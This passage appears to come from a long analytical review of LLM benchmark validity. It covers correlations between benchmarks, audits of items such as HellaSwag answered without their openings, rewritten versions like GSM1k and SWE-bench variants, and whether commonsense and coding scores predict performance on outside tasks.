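The choice of questions within a benchmark has a similar effect. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models using questions that don't favour particular model families. On five benchmarks, the new rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 with the originals. But on four of the five, among pairs of models from different families that had originally scored within one point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order. That was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with comparable random selections of questions.

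### How closely one score can follow two benchmarks

Combining two benchmarks into one score loses information unless they agree perfectly, and their correlation sets a limit on how well the combination can represent both. Express the two sets of scores, s₁ and s₂, in standard deviations, and let r be their correlation. Their sum has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2r. For any combined score c,

corr(c, s₁) + corr(c, s₂) = corr(c, s₁ + s₂) × √(2 + 2r)

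No correlation can exceed 1, so the two on the left add up to at most √(2 + 2r). The smaller of them is at most half of that:

ceiling = √[(1 + r)/2]

An equal-weight average of the two benchmarks reaches this ceiling, and adding more benchmarks can't raise it. Unequal weights bring the combined score closer to one benchmark and further from the other.

| Pair of benchmarks | r | Ceiling | Pairs of models in the same order as on each benchmark |
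|---|---|---|---|
| BBH and MMLU-Pro | 0.96 | 0.99 | 95% |
| Typical pair in one category (Epoch AI) | 0.79 | 0.95 | 89% |
| MATH and MuSR, all models | 0.50 | 0.87 | 83% |
| MATH and MuSR, 188 selected models | −0.64 | 0.42 | 64% |

The last column assumes bell curves, and the ceilings are approximate because the formula is for Pearson correlations and these are Spearman correlations. Sha and Zhao emphasise the 0.42, but it applies only to the sample in which the correlation between MATH and MuSR changes sign. On the full leaderboard, an average of the two could correlate fairly well with both.

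The average score across a typical category is also a reasonable summary of how its benchmarks rank models, whatever causes the benchmarks to agree. If ten mathematics benchmarks all correlated 0.79 with one another, their average would correlate 0.90 with each. The average is less useful for choosing between two models with similar averages, which could easily have different strengths.

### Whether to drop redundant benchmarks

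One reason to drop a benchmark is the cost of running it. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, and if BBH already predicts its ranking of models almost perfectly, running both adds expense but little information. Removing MMLU-Pro from the Open LLM Leaderboard changes the leaderboard's effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, whereas removing IFEval changes it by 0.30. Sha and Zhao suggest treating two benchmarks as redundant if they correlate above 0.9, and accepting a new benchmark only if its correlation with every existing one is below 0.7.

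The 0.7 rule would exclude most benchmarks for an ability that another benchmark already measures, since the typical correlation within a category is 0.79. It also favours noisy benchmarks. If a new benchmark and an existing one have a true correlation of 0.95 but each has a reliability of 0.7, their observed correlation will be only about 0.67, so the new one would pass. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge the same problem with their own measure of uniqueness, which is the share of a benchmark's variance that is not predictable from the other benchmarks. They scored each of their 12 benchmarks by multiplying that share by how widely the benchmark spreads the models, and used these scores to choose four. Those four account for 78.5% of the total score, but some of that may be noise.

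A small set of benchmarks that covers most of the variance doesn't necessarily preserve the ranking. Wang found that seven of 12 benchmarks covered 90% of the variance in the scores of 148 stronger models. The ranking from seven benchmarks chosen this way had a Kendall correlation of 0.77 with the full ranking, while seven chosen at random averaged 0.79.

Preserving the full ranking is a questionable goal if that ranking counts something twice. Sha and Zhao searched every set of four benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard for the one that best reproduced the ranking from all six. They found that IFEval, MATH, BBH and MMLU-Pro did so best, and this set includes both benchmarks in the redundant pair.

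A stronger argument for keeping redundant benchmarks is that their agreement may not last. If a new training method raised scores on BBH but not on MMLU-Pro, users of a leaderboard that had dropped MMLU-Pro would not see the difference. Wang adds that overlapping benchmarks protect against overfitting, since a developer who tunes a model to BBH's particular questions will gain less on MMLU-Pro.

Some evidence suggests that agreement between benchmarks varies with the strength of the models. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard's models by average score and calculated effective dimensionality for groups of 500 neighbours. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. In repeated samples, the difference between the upper-middle and strongest groups was 1.08, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 1.35. Sha and Zhao suggest that developers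 of the best models train them in more varied ways, some concentrating on reasoning and others on following instructions or on knowledge.

The low effective dimensionality in the upper-middle group could reflect closer agreement between the benchmarks, as Sha and Zhao think, or a trade-off between them. Models in one group have similar averages by construction, so a model that does better on one benchmark will tend to do worse on others. Effective dimensionality ignores the sign of a correlation, so one strong trade-off gives as low a value as one general ability.

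Wang included every model above a given rank instead of comparing separate groups, and found a steady rise:

| Models on the Open LLM Leaderboard | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|
| All | 1.78 |
| Top half | 2.45 |
| Top fifth | 3.17 |
| Top tenth | 3.94 |

Some of this rise would occur even if the abilities were related in the same way at every level, because correlations fall when the range of models is narrower. Whatever the cause, the benchmarks overlap less among the models a buyer is likely to choose between. Dropping a benchmark because it is redundant across all 4,576 models could therefore remove information about the best ones.

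The choice of benchmarks to keep also goes out of date. GSM8K was one of four that Wang's method nearly always selected. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked 158 benchmarks using models released from 2025 to April 2026 and put GSM8K 140th. They scored each benchmark on how well it separates models, how much room for improvement is left and how many capable models report results on it. GSM8K did badly on all three, especially room for improvement.

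Lin and Lin propose keeping every benchmark but making similar ones share their weight. They collected developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Using all the available benchmarks instead of a selected ten raised the average correlation with the rankings on hidden benchmarks from 0.80 to 0.84. They also hid benchmarks closely related to each hidden one, so near-copies can't explain the gain. But when they removed 38 benchmarks that developers may have run inconsistently, the gain was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

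Sharing weight made almost no difference to these predictions, but it limited double counting. Adding four copies of a benchmark moved models by an average of 1.95 places under equal weights and 0.63 under shared weights. When only a quarter of the models had scores on the copies, sharing weight made the ranking slightly less stable than equal weights did. This was no longer the case once Lin and Lin calculated the weights separately for each model.

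Their method judges how similar benchmarks are by comparing written descriptions, which risks the jingle fallacy. After accounting for general ability, Lin and Lin found almost no relation between how similar the descriptions of two tasks were and how closely their scores agreed. The tasks came from BIG-bench, the collection from which BBH is drawn. The method can therefore detect a benchmark that appears twice under similar descriptions, but it could miss a pair like BBH and MMLU-Pro, which have different descriptions but produce nearly the same rankings.

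## Audits and rewritings of the questions

BBH is labelled a reasoning benchmark and MMLU-Pro a knowledge benchmark, yet they rank models almost identically, so neither a label nor a correlation shows which abilities a benchmark's items require. Researchers can investigate this more directly by auditing a benchmark, which means reading its items and checking its answers and scoring. They can also change details of the items that shouldn't matter to the ability, such as the names in a word problem, and see whether the scores change.

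### How papers define and sample what they measure

Bean and colleagues audited papers that introduce benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. They used a language model to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 and recorded how each paper defined, sampled and scored what its benchmark was meant to measure. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the 445 papers.

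| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for a similar ability | 35.2% |
| Drew at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers that merely argued that their design captured what users want. Nearly two thirds of the papers didn't compare their benchmark with similar ones, which is the first step in checking convergent validity.

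Sampling matters because a benchmark's items stand for a much larger set that its developers could have used. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, which bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would therefore be weak evidence of how well it handles the same mathematics with awkward numbers. Convenience sampling means choosing items because they are readily available. The review reports that 12.3% of the papers relied on it entirely and another 27.0% partly, but elsewhere gives 27.0% as the total.

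These counts are approximate because many of the questions required judgement. Two reviewers separately assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer for about 76% of papers. The review covers what papers report, and a benchmark can be valid even if its developers never showed it.

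### HellaSwag without its questions

Zellers and colleagues built HellaSwag because BERT could often pick the right ending in SWAG without seeing the opening. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues found in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) that newer models can often do the same in HellaSwag.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first checked all 10,042 items of the public test set for faults, and a sample of its judgements was compared with those of two people. It found grammatical errors or typos in 30.9% of the openings, 24.1% of the correct endings and 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings. In 85.1% of items, at least one wrong ending was implausible even without the opening, such as one that recommends improving the colour of a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". In 8.0% of items, more than one ending was acceptable.

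Chizhov and colleagues then removed the opening and tested ten models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. In the main version of the test, a model's answer was the ending to which it gave the highest average probability per token (a word or piece of a word). These are the results for six of the models, with accuracies added up from the paper's breakdown of right and wrong answers:

| Model | Accuracy with the opening | Accuracy without it | Same answer both times |
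|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 87% | 65% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84% | 62% | 71% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 70% | 52% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 47% | 69% |
| Pythia 1B | 46% | 37% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 42% | 32% | 65% |

Across all the tests, an average of 68% of answers stayed the same. When Chizhov and colleagues replaced the opening with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, the average was about 65%. Memorised answers can't be the main reason, because the models also repeated many of their mistakes. Pythia gave the same wrong answer both times on 39% of items and the same right answer on 32%.

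A model can use the opening and still choose the same ending without it, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the opening. Accuracy fell by 7 to 22 points without the opening, so the models did use it. Removing the opening had a larger effect on OLMo 2 32B when the model saw all four endings together and named its choice. It kept only 50% of its answers, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 50%.

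The ranking matters more than the 68% for comparing models. The ten models' accuracies with and without the opening have a Spearman correlation of 0.99, and the only two models that change places are one point apart. HellaSwag therefore ranks these models almost identically whether or not they have to infer what happens next. Common sense might still contribute to the ranking, because the stronger models also gained more from seeing the opening. But the ranking can't be evidence of common sense if a test that doesn't require it produces nearly the same ranking. Because the models range from 1 to 32 billion parameters, almost any language test might rank them similarly.

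WinoGrande's answer options, by contrast, are single words that give no clue to the answer without the sentence they belong to. Gemma 3 12B scored 59% on it with the sentence and 50%, the level of guessing, without. On PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical knowledge that also has two options, the same model scored 86% with the question and 77% without. Scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande correlated at 0.95 in Ilić and Gignac's data, so scores on two benchmarks can correlate almost perfectly even though models can solve much of one, and none of the other, from the answer options alone.

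The wrong options also determine much of a multiple-choice benchmark's difficulty. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested models on HellaSwag, MMLU and other benchmarks after adding noise that stopped the wrong options from competing with the right one. Accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

### Rating items by the abilities they demand

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, is a method for auditing thousands of items at once. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) used it in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o gave each item a level from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, following written descriptions of each level. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes. On a sample of items,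 GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, illustrate the scales with a logic puzzle. In the puzzle, every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. The model has to work out that nothing follows about how A and E are related. They suggest rating the puzzle at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other people's minds.

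The same scales also describe models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it solves half the items, counting only items whose demands on the other scales are no higher. One mid-sized model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K item demands only 2, 1 and 0, so the model should find it easy. These are its scores on four benchmarks that people use to test reasoning:

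| Benchmark | Score | What the items demand |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Little reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | More reasoning |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning at levels 4 and 5 |

A difference in difficulty would explain the 77-point gap between GSM8K and OlymMATH Hard, so the gap is not evidence that they measure different abilities. But the model scores slightly lower on GPQA than on OlymMATH Easy, even though GPQA requires less reasoning. GPQA scores depend partly on knowledge, which the label "reasoning" leaves out.

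Zhou and colleagues then checked whether benchmarks test the abilities their developers say they test. They called a benchmark sensitive to an ability if the levels of that ability its items demand averaged at least 2, with a standard deviation of at least 1. They called it specific if the average was below 2 for every ability it wasn't supposed to test. No benchmark met both standards, and a separate set of 20 reasoning benchmarks had the same problems.

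In a post promoting the method, the ADeLe Team turned these results into percentages for 14 benchmarks. For example, OmniMath's developers say it tests olympiad mathematics, which corresponds to four of the scales. The benchmark was sensitive to two of those and to two others, attention and identifying relevant information. Two of the six abilities were therefore both intended and measured, which gives 33%. Nine of the 14 benchmarks scored 0%, including a test of logical and spatial reasoning that was sensitive only to abstraction and identifying relevant information.

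These percentages make the benchmarks look worse than they probably are. A benchmark whose items all demanded level 4 in quantitative reasoning would fail the sensitivity test because its levels didn't vary, even if it separated strong models well. Some mismatches may also reflect the jangle fallacy, since the ratings for abstraction and logical reasoning correlate above 0.8 across items. And an ability that an item demands doesn't necessarily affect the ranking. If every model can read well enough to understand GSM8K, reading doesn't explain any of the differences between their scores.

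The ratings do help predict which items a model will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to make this prediction from the ratings. Its average AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.84 on new items from tasks used in training and 0.75 on benchmarks not used in training.

ADeLe also avoids a weakness that its developers point out in factor analysis. Factor analysis can't find an ability that all current models have, or that none has, because such an ability produces no differences between them. ADeLe's ratings of the items don't depend on which models exist. For the same reason, the ratings can't show which abilities vary together across models, so researchers still need correlations for that.

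### Lower scores and changed rankings

Rewriting the items tests a benchmark more directly than rating them does, but a lower score can mean two different things. In this invented example, three models take a benchmark and one of two rewritten versions:

| Model | Original | Rewriting 1 | Rewriting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 82 | 76 |
| B | 85 | 77 | 83 |
| C | 70 | 62 | 62 |

Both rewritings lower the average score by 8 points. With the first, every model loses the same amount, so the original scores were too high but ranked the models correctly. With the second, model A loses 14 points and model B only 2, so B overtakes A. Only the second rewriting undermines comparisons between models. The first matters for estimating how many problems a model will solve, but it doesn't change the scores' correlation with another benchmark.

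How well a ranking survives depends on how much the drops vary compared with the original scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, the drops have a standard deviation of d, and the two are unrelated, the correlation between the original and rewritten scores is

r = s / √(s² + d²)

If the drops vary by 2 points and the scores by 8, the correlation (r) between the original and rewritten scores is 0.97. If the scores of the leading models vary by only 1 point, the same drops give an r of 0.45. Rewriting the questions can therefore leave the ranking of all models nearly unchanged but still change the order of the leading models.

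If models keep their ranking after a benchmark's questions are changed, that supports the benchmark only if the change was irrelevant to the ability being tested. Models kept their ranking on HellaSwag after the removal of text that should have been essential, which is a reason to doubt the benchmark.

### School mathematics

The best-known rewriting of a mathematics benchmark is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modeled on GSM8K. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write the problems without language models and kept them private, so no model could have trained on them. The writers aimed for the same number of steps as in GSM8K, and the team discarded problems until the sizes of the answers also matched.

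A new benchmark needs to match the old one in difficulty because models often do worse on new benchmarks, and this could be either because the new one is harder or because contamination had inflated their scores on the old one (Deveci and Ataman, 2025, *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*). Zhang and colleagues found little sign that GSM1k was harder than GSM8K. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8K. Two language models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

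The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text word for word tended to have larger drops (Spearman correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that some had partly memorised the benchmark. Memorisation doesn't explain all of their success, though, since Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

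These drops were uneven, so they resemble the second rewriting in the invented example. A model that gained 8 points from contamination could outrank a better model on GSM8K. This would only modestly change a ranking of all models, because GSM8K scores then ranged over far more than 8 points. It would matter most among models with similar scores, including some near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard that did much worse on GSM1k.

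*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changed existing problems instead of commissioning new ones. The cookie problem, for example, might become one in which Omar bakes six batches of two dozen for 18 people, so the answer changes from 6 to 8 but the steps stay the same. According to a summary in *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), accuracy fell by up to 10% on GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus, a similar set. But changing the numbers can also change a problem's difficulty. Zhang and colleagues note that models can fail on a problem with large numbers even if they can solve it with small ones, so the researchers matched the sizes of the answers.

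### Harder mathematics

School problems are now too easy to separate leading models, so researchers have begun rewriting harder ones. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) uses problems from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for AI systems. It rephrases them, renames their variables, moves them to a different setting, or adds typos or irrelevant information. It lists problems on which leading models became less accurate after such changes. These examples show that strong models can still fail in this way, but not how often they do or whether the models' ranking would change.

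*FormInv* (2026) compares nine models on several kinds of paraphrase of mathematics items. The models' ranking depended on the kind of paraphrase, and Kendall correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.00 to 0.91. When the paraphrase changed the order of a comparison, GPT-4o never failed and tied for first place, while Claude Sonnet failed on 16.7% of items and came seventh. When the paraphrase replaced a term with its definition, Claude Sonnet failed on 6% and came third, while GPT-4o failed on 10% and came seventh.

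These rankings measure how rarely a model fails after a paraphrase, not how many problems it solves, so they could reverse while the order of the models' scores stayed the same. They are also imprecise, because the smallest group of paraphrases has 24 items and one failure there changes a model's failure rate by about 4 percentage points. *FormInv* advises caution about the lowest correlations. Still, the results make it doubtful that resistance to paraphrasing is a single trait that one kind of paraphrase could measure.

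### Code

Mahmud and colleagues took 28 coding items from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, and rewrote the software around them without changing what it does. They made 14 types of change, including swapping the two branches of a condition, renaming variables and adding code that never runs. They tested four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5), each with two scaffolds, which are programs that let a model search files and run commands. This gave 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

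Mahmud and colleagues had each combination attempt every original item 20 times and 20 rewritten versions of it once each, to allow for random variation between runs. Success rates were lower on the rewritten versions in 13 of the 16 combinations. The largest average drop was 6.7 points, and six of the drops were statistically significant.

Mahmud and colleagues ranked the four models for each scaffold and benchmark before and after the rewriting, and the order was the same in three cases out of four. In the other, MiniMax and Qwen changed places, but they had been only 0.2 points apart. This is the best evidence so far that a ranking of recent coding models can stay the same after the questions are rewritten. However, it covers only four models, and Opus 4.5 had already solved every item, which favours it in the ranking.

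The size of the drop was much less consistent than the ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with one scaffold and 5.5 with the other. Opus's drop of 6.7 points on SWE-bench Pro came mostly from three items, on which its success rate fell by 50, 40 and 35 points. Some of the changes also made the task harder in a way that arguably should affect the score. In one case, Opus searched the code for a word from the bug report and found decoys added during the rewriting.

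Rewriting the code around a fault doesn't change the fault itself, so a model that remembers the repair could still do well. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a study by Liang and colleagues that used different faults instead. OpenAI's o3-mini repaired most faults in SWE-bench but did worse on faults from outside the benchmark. The outside faults may have been harder, an ambiguity that GSM1k's matching was designed to avoid.

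Changing the scoring had a larger effect on rankings than rewriting the code. The tests that SWE-bench uses for scoring can miss mistakes. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites an audit of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the accepted repairs were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified and rescored the top 30 agents, which are combinations of a model and a scaffold. These are five of them:

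| Agent | Original score | Score with stricter tests | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 to 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 to 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3 to 8 |
| mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 14 to 19 |
| mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 56.8% | 15 to 22 |

Every agent in the table lost at least 12 points, but the ranks changed because some lost more than others. Their losses differed by at most 5.4 points, which is enough to move an agent many places because only about 8 points separated the first agent from the 29th on the original benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro rose in rank with one scaffold and fell with the other, so the leaderboard can't be read as a ranking of models. Among the five agents in the table, only the top two changed places with each other.

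Scores on GSO, SWE-fficiency and a similar benchmark, SWE-Perf, depend on measurements of how fast code runs. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* reran the benchmarks' reference solutions on several machines. The solutions met their benchmark's own rules for a valid item every time for 411 of 498 items in SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf. Unstable items may therefore be another reason, besides different scoring rules, why GSO and SWE-fficiency scores have a correlation of only 0.45.

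## Whether scores predict performance on other tasks of the same kind

A benchmark has criterion validity if its scores predict performance on outside tasks that need the same ability. This requires separate evidence, because a benchmark can rank models the same way after its questions are rewritten and still be poor at predicting how they perform on other tasks.

Scores on one benchmark are more likely to predict scores on a similar benchmark than performance on other tasks of the same kind. For example, models' scores on HellaSwag and PIQA may correlate partly because models can answer many items on both from the options alone. That skill is little help when a model has to work out what a customer wants from a vague email.

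### What a prediction has to beat

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* points out that benchmark scores correlate strongly even across different subjects. Almost any benchmark will therefore predict performance on almost any task to some degree. To show that a commonsense benchmark measures something specific, a researcher has to first predict performance on a task outside the benchmark from model size and unrelated benchmark scores, then check whether adding the commonsense score improves the prediction.

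The share of variance that two predictors explain together is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the outside task and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. In an invented example, a general index correlates 0.9 with success at answering emails and 0.8 with a commonsense benchmark. If the benchmark and the emails share nothing beyond general ability, they will still correlate 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A researcher who calculated only that correlation would find that the benchmark explains 52% of the differences between models. But the index alone explains 81%, and adding the benchmark leaves the figure at 81%. If the benchmark correlated 0.80 with the emails instead, adding it would raise the figure to 83%.

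### Commonsense benchmarks and eight outside tasks

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested commonsense benchmarks against this standard. They ran 23 open-weight models from six families on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQA, a benchmark about people's intentions and reactions, and on a revised version of each. WinoWhat and PIQA-RUP paraphrase the items of WinoGrande and PIQA, while GoldenSwag and a filtered Social IQA leave out problematic items from HellaSwag and Social IQA. They also used three control benchmarks, which cover grammar, graduate-level science, and formal logic with college mathematics. The models have 1 to 72 billion parameters and date from 2022 to 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

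The eight outside tasks require a model to work out something that the text leaves unstated:

| Group | Task | Items | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional | CEI | 31 | What a speaker feels |
| | SARC7 | about 100 | What type of sarcasm a remark contains |
| | False Beliefs | about 192 | What a character with outdated information believes |
| Pragmatic | Implicature | about 121 | What a sentence suggests without stating it |
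| | Presupposition | about 201 | What a sentence takes for granted |
| | Indirect Requests | about 64 | Whether a remark is really a request |
| Events and physics | TimeDial | 60 | Which time expression fits a conversation |
| | TRIP | about 100 | Whether a series of physical actions makes sense |

On every benchmark and task, a model's answer was the option to which it gave the highest average probability, with a correction on four tasks for its general preference for certain labels. Gevers and Daelemans measured success by accuracy and by macro-F1, which counts every answer label equally, so that a model can't do well by always giving the commonest label. (For TimeDial they used only accuracy.)

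All the revisions except WinoWhat left the rankings of models much as they were. This is unsurprising for HellaSwag, since removing the openings of its items barely changed the rankings in Chizhov and colleagues' audit. The average correlation among the four original benchmarks was about 0.92, compared with about 0.75 among the four revisions, and WinoWhat seems to account for most of the difference.

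None of the revisions reliably improved the prediction of outside tasks, and WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, made one prediction much worse. WinoGrande scores correlated 0.88 with False Beliefs scores, but WinoWhat scores correlated only 0.35. Paraphrasing should not change the common sense needed to answer, so either it added noise or the WinoGrande ranking depends partly on the exact wording of its sentences.

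Across all eight tasks, the benchmarks' average correlations with task accuracy ranged from 0.25 for WinoWhat to 0.38 for PIQA. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by about six places. The average difference between two random orderings of 23 models would be 7.7 places, so the benchmarks predicted rankings only modestly better than chance. Typically, about one or none of the top three models on a benchmark were also in the top three on a task.

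The averages combine tasks with very different results. The significant positive correlations were mainly for False Beliefs and TRIP. SARC7 had some, depending on the measure of success, while CEI, Presupposition, TimeDial and Indirect Requests had none. For Implicature, several of the macro-F1 correlations were significantly negative, so models that did better on commonsense benchmarks tended to do worse on this task.

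Some control benchmarks also predicted performance on outside tasks. MMLU-Redux, which includes logic and mathematics, predicted False Beliefs, and the grammar benchmark predicted accuracy on TimeDial. Gevers and Daelemans therefore calculated partial correlations that controlled for model size, model family and scores on the control benchmarks. They also corrected for the number of tests, because about three of the 64 correlations between the eight benchmarks and eight tasks would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no real relationship existed. No partial correlation remained significant after this correction, although some were still large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP.

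This null result is weak evidence that the benchmarks add nothing, because nine control variables are a lot for 23 models. Five variables distinguish the six model families, one measures size, and three are control benchmarks. With this many controls, a partial correlation must reach about 0.53 to pass the usual significance threshold, and about 0.79 to pass the corrected threshold if it is the only real effect among the 64 tested. (Both figures would be slightly lower if the control benchmarks were combined into a single score.) A true partial correlation of 0.5 would miss even the uncorrected threshold more than half the time.

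Small test sets also weaken the correlations. CEI has 31 items, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 9 points on its score, and CEI could hardly have correlated strongly with anything. But small size can't explain every failure, because Presupposition has the most items of the eight tasks and its positive correlations weren't significant after correction either.

Gevers and Daelemans also tested whether commonsense scores help to predict how an unfamiliar family of models will do. They fitted a prediction to five families, applied it to the sixth, and repeated this until every family had been left out once. An R² of 0 on the left-out models means that the prediction is no better than guessing the average score every time, and a negative R² means that it is worse. These are the results for the two tasks with the most consistent gains:

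| Task and measure | R² from size and controls | R² with the best set of commonsense scores added |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs, accuracy | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| False Beliefs, macro-F1 | −0.42 | 0.27 |
| TRIP, accuracy | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| TRIP, macro-F1 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Presupposition also had a positive R² on both measures, but lower (0.24 and 0.08). Implicature and Indirect Requests had a positive R² only for macro-F1, and TimeDial had one for accuracy. For CEI and SARC7, every prediction was worse than guessing the average.

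The gains on False Beliefs and TRIP are large, but the original predictions were very poor. Many of the smaller models probably score close to chance on graduate-level science and college mathematics, so two of the three controls may do little to distinguish them. HellaSwag and WinoGrande are easier and could be better measures of general ability for these models. If so, adding them would improve the predictions even if they didn't measure common sense in particular. A fairer test would use controls about as easy as the commonsense benchmarks.

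Gevers and Daelemans suggest that performance on False Beliefs and TRIP is easier to predict because these tasks most resemble the benchmarks. Both involve choosing the option that fits a described situation, and TRIP is especially close to HellaSwag and PIQA. These two tasks are therefore a weaker test of criterion validity than the other six, where benchmark scores predicted performance inconsistently or not at all.

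They then checked whether benchmarks predict tasks in their own subdomain better than other tasks. If so, Social IQA should best predict social tasks, and PIQA and HellaSwag should be better at predicting tasks about events and physics. The evidence for this was limited. Physical and event tasks came closest to the expected pattern, social tasks fitted it in only one of two comparisons, and pragmatic tasks showed the opposite pattern. Across all pairs, matched benchmarks and tasks correlated less strongly than mismatched ones.

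The overall comparison is weaker evidence against separate subdomains than it seems, because Gevers and Daelemans counted all four benchmarks as relevant to the pragmatic tasks. As a result, 12 of the 19 matched pairs of original benchmarks and tasks involve a pragmatic task, and none of the 13 mismatched pairs do. The negative correlations on Implicature would therefore lower only the matched average. The results within the social and physical groups are better evidence, and they also give little support to separate subdomains. WinoGrande, which the study didn't assign to the social group, was an excellent predictor of False Beliefs.

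### Coding benchmarks and programmers' choices

The outside tasks for common sense were research tests with answer keys. For coding, *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which preceded the same team's EDIT-Bench, used the choices programmers made at work. The team released an extension for a popular code editor that shows two suggested completions, each from a different model. The programmer accepts one with a keystroke or ignores both and keeps typing. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

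Chi and colleagues used these votes to rank the AI models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which an AI model's chance of winning a vote depends on how much stronger it is than its opponent. This is the Rasch formula from item response theory, with a second AI model in place of the test item.

Chi and colleagues' ranking had almost no correlation with LiveBench (Spearman correlation 0.10), LiveCodeBench (−0.15) or BigCodeBench (−0.10), three coding benchmarks with fixed scoring rules. It correlated more strongly with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers in a chat window, at 0.62 for the coding section and 0.48 for the general ranking. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to their more realistic mix of tasks and users. Most tasks involved filling a gap in existing code, in any of 103 programming languages, whereas many benchmarks pose self-contained problems like those in coding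 competitions. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini tended to do better on the benchmarks than with programmers.

Ten models are too few to establish how weak the relationship is. A correlation of 0.10 over ten models has a 95% interval of about −0.57 to 0.69, and a correlation of 0.62 has an interval of −0.02 to 0.90. Five of the ten models also had similar strengths, so their order was partly due to chance, which lowers the ranking's correlation with any other measure.

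The comparison also mixes subject with method, the problem that Campbell and Fiske designed their table to solve. Copilot Arena and Chatbot Arena both rank models by people's votes between two outputs. Even Chatbot Arena's general ranking, which covers conversation of every kind, correlated more strongly with the programmers' choices than any coding benchmark did. Only 2.6% of the inputs in Chatbot Arena's coding section involved filling a gap in code, so the two arenas probably don't agree mainly because their tasks are similar. People may prefer certain models' style in both settings.

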